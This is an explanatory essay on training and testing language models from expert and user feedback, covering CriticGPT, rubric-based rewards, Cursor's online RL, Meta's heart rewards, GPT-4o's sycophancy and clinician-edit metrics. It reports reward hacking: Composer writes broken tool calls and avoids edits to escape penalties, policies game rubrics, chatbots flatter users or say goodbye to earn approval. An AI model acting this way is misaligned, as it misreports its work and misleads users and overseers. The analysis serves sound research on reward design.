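OpenAI used this method in 2024 for CriticGPT, a model that comments on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then explained each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

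The same contractors then ranked three AI-written critiques alongside their own explanation. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train CriticGPT. Knowing the bug made the ranking easier, because contractors could see at once whether a critique had found it. They agreed with one another less often when ranking critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

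Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and they preferred model-written critiques in 63% of cases on ChatGPT's own errors. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues stress that better reviewers surely exist.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique and could delete or add comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. The researchers could also make CriticGPT write more or fewer comments, and longer lists included more real bugs but also more invented ones.

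Inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than those that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, so a critic trained mainly on them may learn to detect the wrong kinds of bugs. The code samples were also short, and McAleese and colleagues never tested whether models trained on the improved human judgements wrote better code, because the experiment would have cost too much.

OpenAI later judged CriticGPT unsuitable for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a successor that can search a whole project and run its code. It aims to make only comments for which this value is positive:

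P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 20 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 31% chance of being right. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer handled over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

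Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one critic for both training and review. During training, false alarms don't waste programmers' time, so the critic should catch as many errors as possible. But programmers will soon stop using a review critic that raises too many false alarms.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic that guesses between two answers will pick the better one half the time, so training that rewards only the choice also rewards lucky guesses and the bad arguments that came with them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' reasons with the comments in HelpSteer3 to measure how often a correct choice came with flawed reasons. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a smaller model trained specifically as a judge.

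The researchers, who work at Alibaba, therefore added a bonus to the reward when a model chose correctly and its main reasons matched the human annotator's. Most of their training pairs had no human comment, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for those. Both models had to keep learning together. As the critic's arguments changed during training, a fixed bonus model became less and less accurate. Paying the bonus only on pairs with comments was worse than paying none. With the full method, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter critic on seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The published average is 64.8%, but the seven scores don't add up to that.)

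Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of what the annotators wrote. They used human comments on 12,000 pairs of answers to supervise a critic on another 48,000 pairs without comments. First, a stronger language model turned each comment into a list of key points. A second model learned to write such lists for new pairs, and a third checked which points the critic had covered. The critic's bonus depends on this score:

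2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points it got right, u the number it missed and e the number it got wrong. Suppose a comparison of two discharge summaries has four key points, and the critic gets two right, misses one and gets one wrong. It scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had missed the last point instead of getting it wrong, it would have scored 4/6, or 0.67, so a false statement costs more than an omission.

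The extra supervision raised average accuracy on seven tests from 65.9% to 69.2% for one model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for another, compared with rewarding only the choice. When Li and colleagues limited it to the 12,000 commented pairs, the second model averaged 67.4%, the same as with no comments. Nearly all the benefit on these tests came from extending the annotators' criteria to pairs they had never seen. Performance improved with each increase in the number of comments, from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

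The critic also helped train other models. Training a small model against it for 100 steps raised the model's Arena Hard score from 15.2 to 21.4, compared with 19.2 for one trained against the choice-only critic.

### From comments to rubrics

A list of key points like those in EnGRICH is a rubric, a set of criteria for scoring a text. Experts often can't state their criteria in advance, but developers can try to infer them from past comments.

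In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned the HelpSteer3 comments into yes-or-no questions with answers. If an annotator wrote that some code fixed the problem but lacked explanations, the record became "corrects the bug: yes" and "includes inline comments: no". A language model extracted 1.2 million such judgements and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers kept only about 100,000, mostly because they required all three annotators to have made a similar point. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and their majority verdict matched the software's in 88.9% of them.

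Requiring experts to agree removes individual quirks, but it would also discard a warning about a dangerous drug if only one of three doctors noticed the danger.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can use a rubric to predict what a reviewer will say. The model reads comments that reviewers attached to particular passages and writes a rubric. It then uses the rubric to predict their comments on other passages, compares its predictions with the real comments, and revises the rubric. After ten rounds, an LLM judge scored the predictions for new documents from 0 to 10. Averaged over nine tasks, the score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with a revised one. Showing the model three similar past comments gave 3.97.

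Most of this gain came from tasks with synthetic comments. In one of them, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. Software had written those comments from an existing rubric, so there was certain to be a rubric to find, whereas human reviewers may not follow any rubric that fits on a page. In the two tasks with human comments, the score rose from 7.98 to 8.71 for student essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals. The gain for research proposals is smaller than the variation between runs.

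### When the score rises and the quality falls

Choosing the best of 20 revisions optimises only lightly against a reward model. Reinforcement learning optimises much harder, because it keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score. This usually improves the text at first, but eventually the policy starts producing outputs that score higher than they should, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this over-optimisation of reward models in 2023.

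Rubrics don't prevent reward hacking. If a hospital's rubric gives a point for mentioning that two documents disagree about a dose, the policy might learn to write "some records may conflict" in every summary, which earns the point but doesn't help the doctor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early case in which models wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), policies also learn to meet a rubric's literal requirements while the text as a whole gets worse.

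Developers can detect the problem by having a stronger judge check the policy periodically. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same outputs every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores is a warning, as is a growing share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. The method also hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one criterion.

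### Going back to the expert

Developers can also stop when quality falls, ask the expert for new comments, and repair the stand-in judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. In each case, another copy of the same model served as the stand-in judge.

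A stronger model, rather than a human expert, wrote a detailed critique of each output and scored it from 0 to 100. The model was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

When the stand-in used a rubric, training worked as follows:

1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert comments on and scores some of them.
2. The expert model turns ten of these examples into a rubric for the stand-in. It repeats this 10 or 20 times, and the researchers keep the three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's on 800 or more other outputs.
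3. The policy trains against the stand-in for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If the average hasn't clearly fallen, the policy returns to step 3. If it has, the process starts again from step 1.

Ye and Benton also fine-tuned the stand-in on the expert's full critiques and scores, starting with 3,000 to 20,000 of them. They added new ones at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 training steps, without waiting for signs of over-optimisation.

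For comparison, they first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores for every output, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. This raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered and how many fewer expert judgements it needed.

| Stand-in | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Basic grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
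| Rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For stories, rubrics were much better than basic instructions, but new rubrics after the first repair hardly helped. For plans, rubrics were no better than basic instructions. Rubrics also used expert time inefficiently, since only ten critiques went into each one and nearly all the rest went to choosing between rubrics or detecting over-optimisation. Giving the stand-in five of the expert's graded examples instead of a rubric mostly failed.

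Fine-tuning worked far better, but it needed a large first batch of critiques. With only a small number, the model standing in for the expert agreed with the expert less than it had before training.

The best evidence for collecting fresh comments comes from a further test with stories. Ye and Benton restarted the policy from scratch and trained it against fixed stand-ins from different rounds. The second- and third-round stand-ins recovered the full gain, but the first-round one, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained policy's stories, did not. Like DAgger, the method teaches the model about situations that arise only after training has begun. The case for repeated updates is weaker for the plans, where further rounds often did little to bring the stand-in closer to the expert.

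### Comments, scores and the choice of examples

One version of the stand-in was trained only on the expert's scores, with as many examples as the most heavily fine-tuned version. In every round, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Each update brought the stand-in's scores back in line with the expert's, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

Leaving out the expert's scores instead did no harm. In this version, the stand-in read the expert's comments, graded the stories itself, and then trained on its own grades with the comments removed. It did as well as a stand-in that had also seen the scores, recovering about 80% of the gain from the same number of examples. If this holds for people, a doctor could explain what is wrong with a summary without having to choose an exact score.

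The score-only stand-in lacked the comments, but it also produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of its weakness may come from grading without reasoning rather than from the missing comments.

Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative outputs for the expert to comment on. They selected outputs where the stand-in's repeated scores varied most, or where it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced better rubrics than picking at random. The difference between two rubrics written from the same examples was larger than the difference between selection methods. Each rubric used only ten examples from a pool of about 100, so careful selection might still help with fine-tuning on thousands.

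To predict whether a stand-in would be useful, they compared its scores with the expert's for several outputs on the same prompt. To a first approximation, one training step changes the expert's average score in proportion to

average of (expert's score × stand-in's advantage)

where the advantage is the stand-in's score for an output minus its average for that prompt. Suppose the stand-in gives two stories 70 and 50, so their advantages are +10 and −10. If the expert gives them 55 and 45, the average is (550 − 450)/2 = 50, and training should help. If the expert's scores are the other way round, it is −50, and training should do harm.

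This helped in choosing between similar rubrics, but it was too optimistic, often predicting improvement while the expert's score was falling. One likely reason is that quality can collapse suddenly, for example when a policy starts to write endless or incoherent stories.

### What a human expert might change

These experiments make a good case for asking experts to explain their judgements, but the strongest evidence about repeated comments comes from a model, Opus, playing the expert. Opus wrote a long critique of every story, whereas a human expert may tire, skip stories or miss errors. Opus's scores for the same text varied by 4 to 5 points, while professional writers can disagree about whether a phrase needs changing at all.

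Opus also judged the final results, so recovering 100% of the gain means that Opus scored the stories as highly as those of a policy trained directly on its scores. Readers may not agree with those scores. In tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, GPT-4o nearly always chose AI text over human text that experts had rated higher, though they did not test Opus 4.1. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

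Real comments would also take a lot of time. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert judgements for the stories, compared with about 150,000 for direct training. A 20-fold reduction, instead of this 50-fold one, would leave about 7,500. If each took the 50 minutes that OpenAI's contractors spent on a critique, that would be 6,250 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. A hospital would have to spread those hours over many doctors, and the stand-in would have to learn from people who don't all want the same summary.

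## Training on users' acceptances and rejections in live products

Popular products collect millions of verdicts a day without asking anyone to write a comment. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. (SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, as Moon reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026), and the editor's name is now Grok Build, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

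Cursor trains the model behind Tab in a loop:

1. The current version shows a suggestion or stays silent.
2. The programmer accepts the suggestion or doesn't.
3. Software turns that response into a reward.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model.
5. Cursor releases the updated version, and its suggestions start the next round.

### How Tab learns when to stay silent

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average:

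0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model learns to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%, because the expected reward is then higher than for making a suggestion. A developer who wants a different threshold t can set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

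Jackson and colleagues contrast this with a filter that an outside programmer found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. A filter can only hide bad suggestions, whereas Cursor's training changes the model that writes them. Copilot's filter was a small separate model that scored each moment using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%.

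Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss, much as with GitHub's update to Copilot. If the old acceptance rate was 30% (an invented figure), 70 of every 100 suggestions were unwanted. In the same period, the new model would show 79 suggestions, of which about 49 would be unwanted. Jackson and colleagues give neither the actual acceptance rates nor details of how they compared the two models.

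### Why the verdicts have to be fresh

Tab's training uses a policy gradient, a calculation of how the average reward would change if the model made each of its choices slightly more or less often. Suppose the model shows a suggestion with probability s, and programmers accept it 10% of the time. The average reward is −0.15s, so training lowers s. Training estimates this effect from what programmers did with the suggestions they saw, without giving the model the 10% figure.

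The estimate is correct only for on-policy data, meaning users' responses to suggestions from the version now in training. Suppose the old version proposed a short completion 90% of the time and a longer rewrite 10% of the time, and the new version does the reverse. Of 1,000 logged suggestions, only 100 would be rewrites, although rewrites now matter most. Counting each rewrite nine times and each completion one-ninth of a time corrects for this, but the result then depends mostly on 100 records. This reweighting can't account for suggestions the old version never made, because the log has no records of them.

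The correction also requires the probabilities that the old model gave to its outputs. Researchers who train on public chat logs usually don't have these, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* notes this limitation for conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Cursor avoids most of the problem by releasing new versions quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next training step.

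### Two loopholes in Composer's training

In 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its model for larger jobs, which reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Most of Composer's training happens in simulated coding sessions, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate than the computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the team also trains the model on real sessions. The team collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. They test the new version and release it if it hasn't become worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

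Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. It reports that edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. The faster responses might also account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

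During this training, Composer learned to exploit two flaws in the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no penalty.

This could happen without the model planning it. Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 from an example discarded for a broken call. Penalizing a failed attempt also shifts probability to the alternatives, as Zhu and colleagues showed for wrong answers in mathematics. Broken calls could gain some of that probability, and training never reduced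 it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second flaw was in how Cursor rewarded edits. Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it could avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward. Tab also receives no penalty when it suggests nothing, but it earns more on average by showing any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

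Leaving failures out of the record changes what training rewards. An unrecorded outcome effectively scores zero, so a model that is usually penalised for trying will gradually produce more of them. If a hospital rewarded a model for having few doses corrected, the model might learn to write "see ward list" in place of every dose. Doctors would have no wrong doses to correct, but they would have to look up every dose.

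Developers are unlikely to foresee every loophole like this. In the simulated sessions described in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes used the command line but none of its other tools. Cursor watches for such behaviors and adds new rewards to correct them.

### When approval itself is the reward

Training on a complete record can still reward the wrong thing if people approve of a response for reasons other than its quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users of the company's chatbot would give a message a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted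 hearts. Each version answered at least a million real prompts. The table shows Meta's own results.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version that gave hearts the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

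The reward model's average score closely tracked the change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. However, hearts measured warmth better than usefulness. Users rarely gave them to refusals, so the reward model penalised even correct refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

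The training data also included every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users never give hearts. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* identifies this as a general problem with implicit feedback, which contains no definite negatives.

In a more public failure, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

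An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, with 0.77 against 0.63. If they count for half, the flattering answer does, with 0.75 against 0.65. OpenAI doesn't give the weights it used. It also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed.

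Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied heavily on users' approval, which the new reward also encouraged.

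OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How much flattery people want

Studies from 2026 suggest that the tension between approval and accuracy goes beyond one faulty update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand showing a severe risk of distorted beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate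 or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. A thumbs-up before sending would have marked the draft as a success. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to the AI.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. In an automated test where a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the version told to be objective ended with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. They were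 also less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the others.

The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the participants weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones. The instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, and people may have disliked only the tone.

Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the one without special instructions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the standard one. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was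 the most useful.

Training on approval therefore probably teaches a model to agree as much as users find comfortable, rather than to flatter them endlessly. That can still be too much agreement for professional work, where a reviewer's objection may be the most valuable part of a response.

### Learning from what users write next

Users also reply in words. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trains on these replies by self-distillation, using the user's next message as the comment in the teacher's prompt. If the user asks for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" become less likely, while an unrelated question such as "What is 27*4?" changes almost nothing.

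The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and it also improved on the four other tests. When they instead trained it on 14,000 conversations picked at random, its AlpacaEval score rose to only 50.7, and its score on a set of hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the AI's answers in the selected conversations cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while self-distillation raised it to 46.1. Older models had written some of those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

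The method can't distinguish an honest complaint from an attempt to talk the model out of a safety rule. It could also teach flattery, because users who demand agreement send follow-up messages too.

### Can users expose a model that cheats?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with cheating. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw in the reward gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want working code, so each exploit becomes a "bug report" that helps Cursor repair the reward.

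This is plausible for faults that users can see. Programmers would soon notice an agent that asks questions instead of editing, although Cursor says its own monitoring caught the problem. But a security flaw can stay in a project for years without anyone noticing, and the edit that introduced it would count as a success if the measure is whether edits stay in the code.

Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished job instead of a single edit. Users will also have more to check. In Cursor's benchmark, drawn from its engineers' coding sessions, the median task involves changing 181 lines.

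In Kongsilp's experiment with a simulated shop, the simulated users knew whether the model had bought the right product. Four of five models that learned only from seemingly clear verdicts stayed close to models trained on the true outcomes for two weeks, but they had lost most of the gain by day 60.

In the customer-service test, customers often thanked the agent when it had failed in ways they couldn't see. After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger of two models solved 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Learning from the true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so misplaced thanks were not the only problem. The difference between the two methods was clearest on airline tasks, where the model solved 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from customers' reactions.

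Tab's reward can be used to estimate how much checking would be enough. Suppose a hospital gives its model 0.75 for a dose that the doctor accepts, −0.25 for one the doctor rejects, and 0 for a request to confirm the dose. Suppose also that doctors reject every wrong dose they check and accept every dose they don't check. If they check 60% of the doses, they accept a wrong one 40% of the time, and the model earns an average of 0.15 for each wrong dose. So when the notes don't contain the dose, the model earns more by inventing one than by asking.

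Inventing a dose stops raising the model's expected reward only when doctors check more than 75% of invented doses. With rewards of 0.1 for an acceptance and −0.9 for a rejection, checking just over 10% would be enough, but the model would also withhold any correct dose with less than a 90% chance of acceptance. The hospital can't choose sensibly between the two reward schemes without knowing how often its doctors check doses, which a log of acceptances doesn't show.

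## Using recorded corrections to test and supervise models

A hospital can also use its doctors' corrections without training on them. It can test each new version of the model on past failures, check whether an LLM judge agrees with its doctors, decide which drafts a doctor should read, and track how often doctors change drafts to detect a decline in quality. A misleading record does less lasting damage in these uses than in training because the model's weights don't change, but it can still lead the hospital to release a worse model.

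### Running old failures through a new model

The metoprolol record makes a simple test. The hospital gives the new model the same ward list and clinic letter as before, and a program checks whether the summary says "25 mg twice daily". This is safer than comparing the whole summary with the doctor's version, because a better text can score lower against a reference that keeps an old system's wording, as with Amazon's Hindi post-edits.

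A test needs more than one run because models choose their words partly at random. If the new version still writes the wrong dose one time in ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the fault won't appear in ten runs, and a 4% chance that it won't appear in thirty.

The model might also pass for the wrong reason, such as always writing 25 mg twice daily. Gardner and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 with what they called contrast sets. They asked the creators of ten language datasets to make small changes to the test examples, usually ones that changed the right answer. Models did worse on the changed examples, by up to 25%. The rewritten film reviews described earlier use the same kind of edit, mainly for training. For metoprolol, the hospital could change the ward list to 50 mg twice daily and count a success only if the model gets both versions right.

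A test made up entirely of an old model's failures makes any new model look better than it is. Suppose that the old and new models each make errors in 10% of summaries, and that their errors are independent. Of 100 summaries that the old model got wrong, the new one will get about 90 right. That looks like a huge improvement, but the new model makes just as many errors overall. Most of them are in summaries that the old model got right, which the test leaves out. The hospital should therefore add drafts that doctors accepted, preferably ones that a second doctor has checked.

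### Checking a judge against clinicians

A program can look up a dose, but it can't easily tell whether a summary leaves out something important. An LLM judge can attempt this, and the archive contains doctors' verdicts to compare with the judge's.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, built such a judge for replies to patients' messages. They started with 610,000 messages from an American hospital's online portal, sent between January 2020 and September 2024. These contained 146,000 cases where a clinician had answered a patient in writing, and nearly all of them became training data. The researchers tested models on three smaller sets:

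- 300 real messages, with replies by four paid nurses who wrote what they would say if they had unlimited time.
- 300 real messages, with the replies that 196 clinicians had actually sent.
- 100 partly synthetic messages, which the researchers could publish, with replies written in the same way as the nurses'.

Their measure, edit-F1, estimates how much of a draft a clinician could keep. The judge takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for a passage in the draft with the same meaning. If there is none, the clinician would have to add that sentence. Any sentences left over in the draft are ones the clinician would have to delete. With m matches, a additions and d deletions, the score is:

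2m / (2m + a + d)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's version has five, two of which match sentences in the draft. The clinician would have to delete eight sentences and add three, so the score is 4/15, or 0.27.

For the judge, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 450 examples. They labelled these themselves and consulted two clinicians about the doubtful ones. On 50 further examples, the judge's match decisions agreed with the labels 96% of the time.

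The published results imply that only about 14 of the 50 examples contained a match, so a judge that always answered "no match" would have scored 72%. One untrained model nearly did this, finding 7% of the matches and still reaching 74% agreement. The fine-tuned judge found nearly all the matches and reported no false ones. But 48 right answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 87% to 99%. All 50 drafts also came from one small medical model, while the judge was then used to grade drafts by much larger ones.

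It is more informative to report separately how many faulty drafts a judge catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags. A developer can then correct the judge's overall count. If the judge catches a share s of the faulty drafts, wrongly flags a share w of the good ones, and flags a share F of all drafts, then:

true error rate = (F − w) / (s − w)

If a judge catches 80% of faulty drafts, wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and flags 17% of all drafts, then the share of drafts that are actually faulty is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. More than half of the flagged drafts are fine.

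The correction works only while s and w stay the same. A new model may make errors that the judge is worse at catching, so the hospital should compare the judge with its doctors again after every major update. It should also not let a model grade its own drafts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried out six models on its own staff's work, models preferred their own output to better human work.

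### How closely models matched the clinicians

The table shows edit-F1 on the 100 public messages. The first three rows are averages over three small models. For the third row, the researchers trained the models with DPO on pairs of replies. A larger model had added content such as follow-up questions to one reply in each pair and removed it from the other.

| Source of the draft | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|
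| Small models, no extra training | 0.16 |
| Small models, SFT on 144,000 real replies | 0.18 |
| Small models, SFT and then DPO | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told which themes good replies cover | 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply | 0.24 |

Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%.

That figure is hard to take literally, because no clinician edited these drafts. The researchers compared them with replies written separately, and one clinician's reply, treated as a draft for another's, scored only 0.24. The best models' drafts were therefore about as close to a given clinician's reply as a colleague's reply was. This is probably near the limit for a model with no information about the individual clinician, and the low score doesn't mean that three quarters of each draft was bad. Clinicians who receive a decent draft may also keep sentences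 they would never have written, as Amazon's post-editors seem to have done, so real editing could be lighter.

A developer can learn more from the kinds of content that were missing than from the overall score. Averaged over the three sets, 36% of clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms, compared with 2% of replies from small models without extra training. Treatment plans appeared in 82% of those models' replies and 19% of clinicians' replies.

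But the 36% depends heavily on how the researchers collected the replies. The paid clinicians filled in a form with a separate box for each theme, including one for questions about symptoms. Of the replies clinicians had actually sent, only 5% asked about symptoms. A hospital that tested a model against its own archive would hardly notice that the model left out these questions, because its busy staff rarely ask them either.

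All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

A draft can be acceptable without resembling what the expert would have written. The AI coding company Cognition therefore built FrontierCode, a test based on whether the people who maintain a software project would merge a change, meaning add it to the project's code.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their judgement into criteria for 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a change that failed them. Others cover lesser matters such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

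One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The program's output was correct, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

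The maintainers also tested their criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, to find where the criteria were too lax. Then they wrote a correct solution that differed from the reference, to see whether it would wrongly fail. If a good change might fail only because it names a function differently, a language model can adapt the test to fit the change.

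SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of real software problems, relies on fixed tests. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Lu and colleagues explain that this happens in such benchmarks because a test may require an exact error message or function name, or behaviour that the instructions never mention. Fixed tests also pass inadequate solutions. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which high-scoring models often wrote changes that maintainers would not have accepted.

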